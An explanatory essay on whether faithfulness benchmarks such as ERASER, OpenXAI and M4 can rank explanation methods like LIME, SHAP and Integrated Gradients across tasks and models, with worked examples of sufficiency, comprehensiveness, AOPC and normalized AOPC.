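# Whether a single faithfulness benchmark can rank explanation methods across tasks and models

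## What a faithfulness benchmark measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and output a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The network outputs no reason for its prediction, and people can't read one from the millions of numbers inside it. Explanation methods supply a reason afterwards, usually by identifying the parts of the input that led to the output. Faithfulness benchmarks score how well these explanations match what the model does, and researchers use the scores to rank the methods.

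A model can make a correct prediction for a bad reason, and its accuracy does not show this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. Their explanation method showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. US law also requires a creditor who turns down a loan to send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that these reasons have to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

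### Attributions, rationales and the methods that produce them

Explanations of this kind come in two forms. An attribution assigns each feature of the input, such as a word or pixel, a number for its contribution to the output. A rationale is a subset of the input, usually some words or sentences, offered as the reason for the prediction. A human rationale is one that a person has marked. An attribution can be turned into a rationale by keeping only the *k* features with the highest numbers.

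Four sources of attributions recur in the literature:

- LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, deletes random subsets of words, records the model's output on each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on copies close to the original.
- SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), averages the change in output that a feature brings when it joins the others, over all the orders in which the features could be added.
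- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline (a black image, for instance) to the real input and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way.
- Attention weights are numbers that many language networks compute in any case, to set how much each word counts in an internal summary of the text; some researchers read them directly as importance.

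With a language model there is also the option of asking the model itself.

These methods can disagree even on a function simple enough to work out by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, so the output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to the first number, because that number is the smaller one all along the straight path from baseline to input. SHAP averages over the orders in which the two numbers can be switched to their input values, and it credits each with half because the output rises only when the second one is switched. Both sets of attributions sum to the full rise, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them "seems somewhat subjective".

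Researchers have disagreed for longer about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) show a negative film review in which the network put high attention on the word "waste". They then constructed a different set of weights that favoured other words, including "was", without changing the rest of the network. The output stayed at 0.01. They argue that neither set of weights can be *the* explanation of the prediction if both produce it. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this conclusion depends on what one means by explanation, and that such constructed weights do badly on a diagnostic test they devised. There is no obvious way to settle the dispute without an agreed test of whether an explanation is true to the model.

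### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what the model did to reach its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. "Posting" is an absurd reason to call a text atheist, but an explanation that highlights the word is faithful if the classifier really used it. A program trained on human-written explanations can produce fluent, sensible reasons that have no connection to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

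Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not grade explanations for faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that human-marked rationales should not serve as the answer key, since they record what a model *ought* to use. Even a measured benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although none of the highlights would explain how the model reached its predictions.

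They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. Users need to know how faithful an explanation is. A graded measure suits benchmarks, which need numbers, but the definition of faithfulness does not by itself determine how to compute them.

### Scoring an explanation by deleting words

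Most of the numbers in use come from erasure tests. If an explanation singles out certain words as the reason for a prediction, deleting those words should change the output, and keeping only those words should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English-language datasets with human rationales, turned the two halves of this idea into the scores that later work has mostly adopted. Write *m*(*x*) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full input *x*, *m*(*r*) for the probability of that same class when the model receives only the rationale *r*, and *m*(*x*∖*r*) for the probability when it receives everything except the rationale. Then:

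$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

A good rationale has low sufficiency, meaning that the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model's confidence falls when the rationale is removed.

In an invented example, a classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to "positive" for the review "Saw it on a rainy Tuesday with my sister. Superb acting. I loved the ending." An explanation method selects "superb acting" and "I loved the ending" as the rationale. The probability is 0.85 when the input is only those two phrases and 0.30 when it is only the rest of the review. Sufficiency is therefore 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, which are both good scores.

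A reader who looks up the same rationale in another paper may find a sufficiency of 0.95. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, subtract the difference from 1, so that higher is better for both scores, and they count any negative difference as zero:

$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max(0,\; m(x) - m(r))$$

Reversing the scale is harmless as long as the reader knows about it, but setting negative values to zero discards information. If the model's confidence had been 0.97 with the two phrases alone, the ERASER score would be −0.07, which suggests that the rest of the review had been lowering the model's confidence. Carton and colleagues' score would be 1, the same as for a rationale that reproduced 0.90 exactly. Negative values are not rare. On one ERASER dataset of yes/no questions, LIME's *average* sufficiency is −0.154.

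### From one deletion to a curve

Both scores need a fixed rationale, and for an attribution that means choosing *k*. DeYoung and colleagues set *k* to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, which is convenient but has little to do with how many words the model used. The usual way around the choice is to delete features one after another, in the order the explanation gives, and to average the fall in output over all the steps. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced this measure for images, where they overwrote small patches with random pixels, the most relevant patch first. They named it the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. In the notation of Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, it reads:

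$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x) - f(p(x, r_{1:i}))\right]$$

Here *f* is the model's output, *N* is the number of features, and *r* is now the order in which features are removed, not a rationale. The term *p*(*x*, *r*₁:ᵢ) is the input after removing the first *i* features in that order. Removing the most important features first gives the AOPC version of comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Removing the least important first gives the AOPC version of sufficiency, where lower is better.

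Suppose the explanation ranks the review's four phrases in this order: "superb acting", "I loved the ending", "with my sister", "saw it on a rainy Tuesday". The classifier might then give the following outputs.

| Phrases removed | Most important first: probability | Fall from 0.90 | Least important first: probability | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
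| 3 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Average | | 0.59 | | 0.24 |

The row for two phrases holds the earlier single-deletion scores, 0.60 and 0.05. Averaging over all four steps barely changes comprehensiveness (0.59) but raises sufficiency to 0.24, mostly because the last step always compares the full review with an empty one. The averaging formula also varies between papers. Samek and colleagues count the untouched input as an extra step with a drop of zero and divide by *N* + 1, which would turn 0.59 into 0.47. ERASER does the same, and it deletes in five blocks (the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words) so that long and short documents can be scored on the same scale. AOPC figures from different papers therefore can't be compared without first checking the formulas.

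The score also depends on how features are removed. Carton and colleagues delete words, Edin and colleagues replace them with a neutral placeholder, and Samek and colleagues substitute random pixels. All three methods can produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that the output may fall because the altered input is strange rather than because the removed part was important. A score therefore applies to one setting, meaning a particular combination of task, dataset, model and removal method.

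### What it means to rank

Ranking explanation methods takes more than sorting them by score, as DeYoung and colleagues' results for film reviews show. All the rows below come from the same trained network, and the last two columns are AOPC scores.

| Method | Agreement with human rationales (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
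| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Ranking the three real methods by agreement with people, which measures plausibility, gives the exact opposite order to ranking them by comprehensiveness, which measures faithfulness. The two faithfulness scores also produce slightly different rankings. LIME leads on both, but attention and gradients change places. A swap like this, when the metric or the setting changes, is called a ranking reversal. This one may be noise, since the gaps behind it are under 0.02, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give their best scores to opposite explanations of the same output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, advises evaluators to use several metrics and report where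 they disagree.

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It runs from 1 for identical orders, through about 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for exact opposites. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of items that both rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the table, the comprehensiveness and sufficiency rankings agree on two of the three pairs, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Spearman's coefficient, which uses the squared differences in rank, is 0.50 for the same data. Both coefficients are coarse when there are few methods. With three methods and no ties, Kendall's can take only four values.

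The word "rank" covers at least three different questions, and evidence on one of them need not bear on the others.

The table above ranks explanation methods on one model. The model, the reviews and the deletion procedure stay fixed, and only the explanation varies.

Researchers also rank models by how faithfully they can be explained, keeping the explanation method fixed and varying the network. They do this to show that an architecture or training technique makes a model more interpretable, and Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared AOPC scores in this way. These rankings can depend heavily on how the scores are scaled. When Edin and colleagues rescaled sufficiency scores on a set of Yelp reviews to the range that each model could reach, the order of the methods within a model barely changed (a Kendall correlation of 0.97 between old and new rankings),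 but the order of the models changed a great deal (0.47).

A practitioner who reads that LIME came first on film reviews and then chooses it for a medical classifier is applying a ranking from one setting to another. Jacovi and Goldberg allowed that a method might be faithful enough for film-review sentiment but not for question answering. Samek and colleagues had already found something similar with images. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network's layers, came first on all three of their photograph collections. Maps based on plain gradients were less consistent. They beat a random ordering on one collection, at least over the early deletions, but did worse than random on another with the same network.

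## The case for one shared benchmark

A researcher who proposes a new explanation method usually also chooses the data, model and metric used to test it. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They report that the field has no standard protocol and no consensus on metrics. Many studies still rely on a few explanations that look right, which makes it easy to pick favourable ones. Researchers can also pick favourable test results. A new method that is no better than its rival, and has an even chance of winning each test, will win at least one of five independent tests 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97).

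Even without deliberate cherry-picking, results from different papers can be impossible to compare, because papers use different AOPC formulas and remove words in different ways. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) takes its formulas for sufficiency and comprehensiveness from ERASER but applies them to the probability of the correct label, while ERASER uses the probability of the predicted label. The two versions differ whenever the model is wrong, and the paper applies its version to models that perform poorly.

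A shared benchmark fixes the data, the models and the scoring code, so any difference between two scores, apart from chance, comes from the explanation methods, and anyone can rerun the comparison. DeYoung and colleagues credit two common test collections, GLUE and SuperGLUE, with rapid progress in language understanding, and hoped that ERASER would do the same for explanations. Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, add that small experiments had already shown specific failures in particular methods, but that nobody knew whether those findings held elsewhere. Nguyen (2025) and co-authors note that many new methods are minor variations on old ones, and still list standardised benchmarking among the open questions.

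### ERASER as a "results board"

The seven ERASER datasets cover quite different tasks, and their texts range from a sentence or two to whole medical papers. The last three columns of the table below give comprehensiveness as an AOPC score, where higher is better. Length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Dataset | Task | Average length | Attention | Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
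| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome in a clinical trial? | 4,761 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |
| FEVER | Does a source support or refute a claim? | 327 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer about a passage true? | 303 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 |
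| CoS-E | Choose the answer to a common-sense question | 28 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 16 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |

One set of scores measures agreement with the human rationales. For a method that selects passages, DeYoung and colleagues count a passage as a match if the tokens it shares with a human rationale make up more than half of all the tokens in either. For attributions, they check whether the tokens people marked have the highest numbers. Annotators often stop once they have marked enough evidence to justify the label, so a method could lose points for finding good evidence they left unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive rationales for parts of three datasets. People agree fairly well on what to mark, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging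 from 0.62 on BoolQ to 0.85 on FEVER.

The other scores are sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which did best in a later comparison of faithfulness metrics. The test needs little compute because it cuts every attribution off at the average length of a human rationale and deletes the whole rationale at once. This takes one extra run of the model, whereas deleting tokens one at a time would take thousands of runs on an average clinical-trial paper. Some systems select a rationale first and then predict from that rationale alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard these as faithful by construction and give them no faithfulness score, so ERASER can't rank them against LIME.

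LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on six of the seven datasets. On Evidence Inference, gradients scored better than LIME on both. Gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets but worse on sufficiency on five.

LIME's lead is somewhat suspect because LIME deletes words, much as the test does. The results on the two long datasets are also weak evidence about any method. DeYoung and colleagues could not run their usual network on such long texts, and the replacement classified poorly, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.43 on Evidence Inference and 0.47 on BoolQ. They observe that methods differ only marginally from random scores when the underlying model is poor.

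DeYoung and colleagues claim that their scores allow reasonable comparisons on specific aspects of an explanation, but they do not claim to have found the most faithful method. They write that how best to measure faithfulness "is an open question", and they released the test sets publicly partly because they did not consider the choice of metrics settled. They prefer to call their leaderboard a "results board" and give no metric priority on it.

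### Known answers in OpenXAI

OpenXAI covers tabular data, such as loan applications and medical records. Agarwal and colleagues wanted at least one dataset where the right explanation is known in advance, which is hard to achieve. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them. A model can learn to use C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that names C and D is then faithful to the model but wrong according to an answer key based on the data.

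Their generator avoids this by using independent features. It places 5,000 points in well-separated clusters and, for each cluster, randomly picks which of the 20 features matter and with what weights. The weighted features then determine the labels. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the most accurate possible model of such data must use the same features as the rule behind the labels. The proof does not cover less accurate models. Logistic regression, one of OpenXAI's two kinds of model, applies the same weights everywhere, so it can't follow a rule that changes from cluster to cluster.

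For logistic regression there is another source of known answers, because the model's coefficients are open to inspection. Agarwal and colleagues use them as the answer key on real data as well. This choice settles much of the ranking in advance. A logistic regression outputs *f*(*x*) = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its gradient for feature *i* is:

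$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x)\,(1 - f(x))\,w_i$$

The factor in front of *w*ᵢ is the same for every feature, so ranking features by gradient gives the same order as ranking them by coefficient. Averaging gradients over several inputs keeps that order, as SmoothGrad does with noisy copies of the input and OpenXAI's version of Integrated Gradients does along a path. SHAP also takes into account how far each feature's value lies from a baseline. Suppose an applicant has an income of 0.1 and an age of 3, both measured from the average, and the coefficients are 2 and 1. The gradient is larger for income (2 against 1), but age contributes more to this applicant's score (3 against 0.2), so SHAP puts age first. Both rankings are true of the model, but only the gradient's matches the answer key. On HELOC, a set of 9,871 applications for home-equity loans, SHAP finds only 20% of the key's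 top features, while the gradient methods find all of them.

Two further metrics need no answer key. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds a little random noise to the top *k* features and averages the change in output:

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\big]$$

Here *x*′ is the noisy copy, and a higher score is better. The matching score for unimportant features (PGU) is computed by adding noise to the rest of the features, and a lower score is better. The published version has 22 metrics: these two, six answer-key metrics, three for stability (how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly), and eleven for differences between groups of people. It applies them to six explanation methods on the synthetic data and seven real datasets.

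Anyone can submit a method, along with its full code, to OpenXAI's public leaderboards. Each dataset and model has a separate leaderboard, with a column for each metric and no overall ranking. Agarwal and colleagues say practitioners can use the leaderboards to choose the method that suits their application. They found trade-offs that an overall ranking would hide. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value, for instance, did badly on faithfulness and stability but gave the smallest differences between groups.

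The results also changed between versions of the paper. A revised version of *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) reports different PGI scores for logistic regression on the HELOC dataset.

| Method | Published version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| Gradients | 0.036 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.036 | 0.076 |
| Gradient × input | 0.036 | 0.046 |
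| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.045 |
| Random scores | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| LIME | 0.029 | 0.076 |

LIME went from last place, behind random scores, to a four-way tie for first. SmoothGrad fell on stability, from often being the most stable method in the published version to scoring in the same range as random attributions in the revision. A team that tests its own method on its own code could make changes of this size without anyone noticing, so the episode supports the case for open benchmarks. Readers also need to know the benchmark's version and each method's settings, because the benchmark's name alone doesn't identify a ranking.

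### Five metrics and one score in M4

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, went furthest towards a single ranking. They complained that earlier benchmarks rarely shared metrics and mostly stuck to one type of data and one model, so they tested explanations of nine image classifiers and five text classifiers. The images are 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection, and the texts are film reviews. The methods include LIME, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and GradCAM, which builds a heat map from the late layers of an image network. Others are designed for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Li and colleagues score them with five metrics:

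- MoRF ("most relevant first") is the AOPC version of comprehensiveness.
- ABPC is the area between that curve and the curve for removing the least important features first. For the invented film review with AOPC scores of 0.59 and 0.24, it would be 0.35.
- Infidelity alters random parts of the input and checks how well the attribution predicts the change in output. Lower is better, unlike for the other four.
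- PScore compares a method's explanation of one model with the average of its explanations of several models.
- SynScore, for images only, uses models trained on photographs with painted patches that reverse the label. A good explanation should point to the patches.

PScore is an odd measure of faithfulness. If two networks classify the same photograph for different reasons, a faithful method should explain them differently, but PScore would give it a lower score for doing so.

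The metrics only partly agree. ABPC, PScore and infidelity tend to rank the same methods highly, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 in magnitude, but MoRF has almost no correlation with PScore or infidelity. The results for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, suggest why MoRF differs. A random ordering scores 0.599 on MoRF and GradCAM scores 0.628, presumably because overwriting an image ruins the prediction fairly soon in any order. On ABPC, they score 0.008 and 0.424. SynScore clearly separates random orderings (0.08) from the three real methods, but it hardly separates those methods from each other, since they all score between 0.998 and 1.

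Li and colleagues nevertheless combine the metrics:

$$\text{AvgScore} = z(\text{MoRF}) + z(\text{ABPC}) + z(\text{PScore}) - z(\text{INFD}) + z(\text{SynScore})$$

INFD is infidelity, and *z* is the number of standard deviations a method lies above or below the average method on the same model. The combined scores for a model therefore always add up to about zero. They measure a method relative to the others in the pool, so adding or dropping a method changes every score. These are the results for the text classifiers. BT-H and BT-T are two versions of Bidirectional Explanations, a method for transformers, and GA is Generic Attribution, an older one.

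| Text classifier | BT-H | BT-T | GA | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1.9 | **2.8** | 0.1 | −0.7 | −5.1 | 1.0 |
| BERT-base | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | **2.0** | −5.6 | 0.3 |
| BERT-large | −0.9 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −4.1 | **3.5** |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −3.7 | **1.9** |
| RoBERTa | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | **2.9** | −2.5 | −0.4 |

Three different methods rank first across five networks that do the same task. The top method changes even within one family of networks, the three BERT models. The rankings are much steadier on image transformers, where the two BT versions take the top two places on all four models.

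Li and colleagues conclude that "no algorithm consistently achieved high faithfulness", and they urge researchers to test methods on a variety of networks. They do not recommend SmoothGrad for text transformers, or any single method overall, but they find that BT generally does well on transformers and that LIME is among the best methods for text. They add that LIME's procedure overlaps with MoRF and ABPC, which raises the same concern as with ERASER. They also acknowledge that film reviews are their only text task and that they left out SHAP.

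### A partial ranking

None of the three teams claims to have a ranking that holds for every use. A more defensible position is that a benchmark need only expose bad methods and rank two methods when the evidence is one-sided. The result is a partial order, in which one method ranks above another if it does at least as well in every comparison and better in at least one. If neither method meets that standard, the pair stays unranked.

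The results of M4 and ERASER can be read this way. M4's six methods for text form fifteen pairs. SmoothGrad loses to each of the other five methods on all five networks, which settles five pairs. In each of the other ten, the order reverses at least once. In ERASER, LIME beats attention in all fourteen comparisons (two scores on seven datasets). LIME and gradients can't be ranked because of the results on one dataset, Evidence Inference, and gradients and attention can't be ranked because the two scores disagree. This falls far short of a full ranking, but it would still be useful to someone who was about to present attention weights as an explanation.

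Even a verdict against a method may apply only to one kind of data. SmoothGrad comes last on every text network in M4, yet it had the best average PGU score on tabular data in the published version of OpenXAI. Li and colleagues suggest that it does badly on text because it adds noise to the numbers that represent words, and the right amount of noise is hard to find. The weaker position also depends on the metric, because failing to beat random scores shows that a method is a poor choice for a setting only if the test works there. If LIME owes part of its lead to its resemblance to the test, some of attention's fourteen losses make it look weaker than it is.

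### When a ranking would transfer

A ranking can survive large changes in the scores. Write the score of method *a* in setting *t* as a sum of three parts:

$$s(a,t) = \mu_a + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{a,t}$$

Here *μ*ₐ is the general quality of the method, *τ*ₜ is the effect of the setting on all methods alike, and *ε*ₐ,ₜ is the effect specific to that method in that setting. Comparing two methods in the same setting cancels *τ*ₜ, so it can't change their order. Method *a* stays ahead of method *b* as long as *μ*ₐ − *μ*_b is larger than *ε*_b,ₜ − *ε*ₐ,ₜ. In ERASER, LIME's comprehensiveness ranges from 0.006 to 0.437, but LIME beats attention in every setting, by 0.008 to 0.332. The order of gradients and LIME changes between settings, so the difference in their setting-specific effects is sometimes larger than the difference in their general quality.

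For a single ranking to transfer, the differences in quality would have to exceed these peculiarities for every method on the list, in settings that nobody has tested yet. Meta-Rank, a later benchmark, examined this directly. The metric would also have to measure faithfulness in both the old and new settings, without favouring a method because it works like the metric. If the ranking combines several metrics, they would have to agree, or each one's weight would need a good reason. M4 gives its metrics equal weight, but Li and colleagues don't argue that each matters equally to faithfulness.

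The procedure would also have to stay the same or make no difference to the ranking. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings from deletion tests are highly sensitive to what replaces the removed features, such as noise or plausible content. The HELOC scores suggest that the details of a benchmark's implementation can matter as much.

Finally, the tested settings would have to resemble the ones where people use the ranking. ERASER contains only English text, OpenXAI uses tables with at most 23 features, and M4 tests its text classifiers only on film reviews. For a hospital that wants to explain a classifier of clinical notes, the closest match is ERASER's dataset of clinical-trial papers. That is the only dataset where LIME did worse than gradients, and the underlying model was too weak for the result to mean much.

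## The case for rescaling scores to each model

Equally good explanations can get different benchmark scores on different models, because the range of possible scores depends on the model. Edin and colleagues argue that researchers can still use a common metric across models if they report each score relative to the best and worst scores possible for that model and input. The proposal matters most to researchers who rank models rather than explanation methods.

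Such comparisons are still common. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for instance, uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects the faithfulness of its explanations. A model with fewer layers may rely on more words or combine them differently. Its faithfulness scores could then change even if LIME and SHAP explained it as well as before.

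### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

Edin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two models that are simple enough to explain perfectly. Each takes four features that are either 0 or 1, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds up the results:

$$f_{\text{spread}}(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_{\text{concentrated}}(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

When all four features are 1, both models output 1.0. Each feature contributes exactly its weight, so the weights are a perfectly faithful attribution. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. The table gives the total fall in output after each removal.

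| Features removed | Spread model, most important first | Concentrated model, most important first | Spread model, least important first | Concentrated model, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Comprehensiveness (higher is better) is 0.75 for the spread model and 0.90 for the concentrated one. Sufficiency (lower is better) is 0.50 for the spread model and 0.35 for the concentrated one. The concentrated model scores better on both, although neither explanation contains a mistake, because it gets most of its output from one feature and removing that feature sharply reduces the output. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be a good property in a model, but they think it should be measured separately.

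The effect is large enough that a wrong explanation of the concentrated model can score higher than the perfect explanation of the spread model. For example, if a method puts the concentrated model's two most important features in the wrong order, the falls are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.775.

The way a model combines its features also matters. Edin and colleagues define two more models, one that joins its features in pairs with "or" and one that joins them with "and". For features that are 0 or 1, "or" gives the larger value of the pair and "and" gives the smaller:

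$$f_{\text{OR}}(x) = 0.7\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\max(x_3, x_4)$$

$$f_{\text{AND}}(x) = 0.7\min(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\min(x_3, x_4)$$

In the OR model, removing *x*₁ alone changes nothing, because *x*₂ keeps the first term at its full value. The output falls fastest when both members of the larger pair go first (falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0). It falls slowest when one member of each pair goes first (0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0). In the AND model, losing either member of a pair is enough to lose the whole term. Removing *x*₁ and then *x*₃ gives falls of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, while the slowest order gives 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0. These are the lowest and highest averages that any order of removal can produce:

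| Model | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Concentrated | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible explanation of the AND model gets a comprehensiveness of 0.65, and the best possible explanation of the OR model gets 0.60. Comparing raw scores would therefore favour the AND model whatever the explanations were. Edin and colleagues suspect that other metrics have similar problems. For example, some metrics count how many features one must delete before the prediction flips, and a model that relies on few features will need fewer deletions.

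### Putting the models on one scale

The lowest possible average is the best possible sufficiency, and the highest is the best possible comprehensiveness. Edin and colleagues use these two limits to define normalized AOPC, or NAOPC:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

This is the formula in the paper's algorithm. The equation in the main text subtracts the highest score in the numerator, evidently by mistake, since the results would then run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1.

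The perfect explanations of the two linear models now get the same comprehensiveness:

$$\text{spread: } \frac{0.75 - 0.50}{0.75 - 0.50} = 1 \qquad \text{concentrated: } \frac{0.90 - 0.35}{0.90 - 0.35} = 1$$

Rescaling changes both models' sufficiency scores to 0, the best possible value. It also changes how the two models compare when a method makes a mistake. If the method reverses the top two features in both models, the raw comprehensiveness is 0.725 for the spread model and 0.775 for the concentrated one. The rescaled scores are 0.90 and 0.77, so the spread model now scores higher. This order is more sensible, because reversing features with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 is a smaller mistake than reversing features with weights of 0.7 and 0.2.

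Kinds of rescaling that take less computation don't solve this problem. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) divides each score by the model's output on the full input. Both linear models output 1.0, so their scores would stay at 0.75 and 0.90. Dividing by the null difference would also leave them unchanged. M4's combined score puts each model on its own scale, but only relative to the other methods in the pool, whereas the limits in NAOPC depend only on the model, the input and how features are removed.

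The idea of a model-specific scale is older than NAOPC. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, hide the words that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model, compute a new explanation and repeat. They measure how much faster performance falls than it does with random hiding, and divide the result by the area that an ideal explanation would get by lowering performance, in its first step, to the level with every word hidden. They intended the score to be comparable across papers, models and tasks. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses the same kind of normalisation and warns that unnormalised scores can't be compared even between the base and large versions of RoBERTa. This ideal is theoretical and may be out of reach for every explanation, whereas NAOPC's limits are scores that some order of the words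 produces.

### Finding the limits

Finding those limits takes the most computation. The exact version of NAOPC tries every order in which the features could be removed. With *N* features there are *N*! orders, which is 24 for the toy models and 479,001,600 for a twelve-word sentence. The model's output depends only on which words are missing, and a twelve-word sentence has just 4,096 sets of missing words, so a program that stored the outputs could avoid most of the work. But the number of sets doubles with each extra word, so an exhaustive search of a whole paragraph is infeasible even with stored outputs.

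For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, had applied to the same metrics. To find the highest score, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Remove each word on its own and record the fall in output.
2. Keep the *B* words with the largest falls as candidate first removals, where *B* is the beam size.
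3. Extend each candidate by every remaining word, and add the new fall in output to its running total.
4. Keep the *B* orders with the highest totals, and repeat until no words remain.

A second search keeps the lowest totals. The two searches together take about *BN*² runs of the model, compared with *N* runs for the raw score. For a text of 100 words and a beam size of 5, that is 50,000 runs instead of 100. Edin and colleagues report that this takes about one minute for such a text on an A100 graphics processor with a BERT model of 110 million parameters, and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. The limits don't depend on the explanation, so researchers can store them and reuse them for every method they test.

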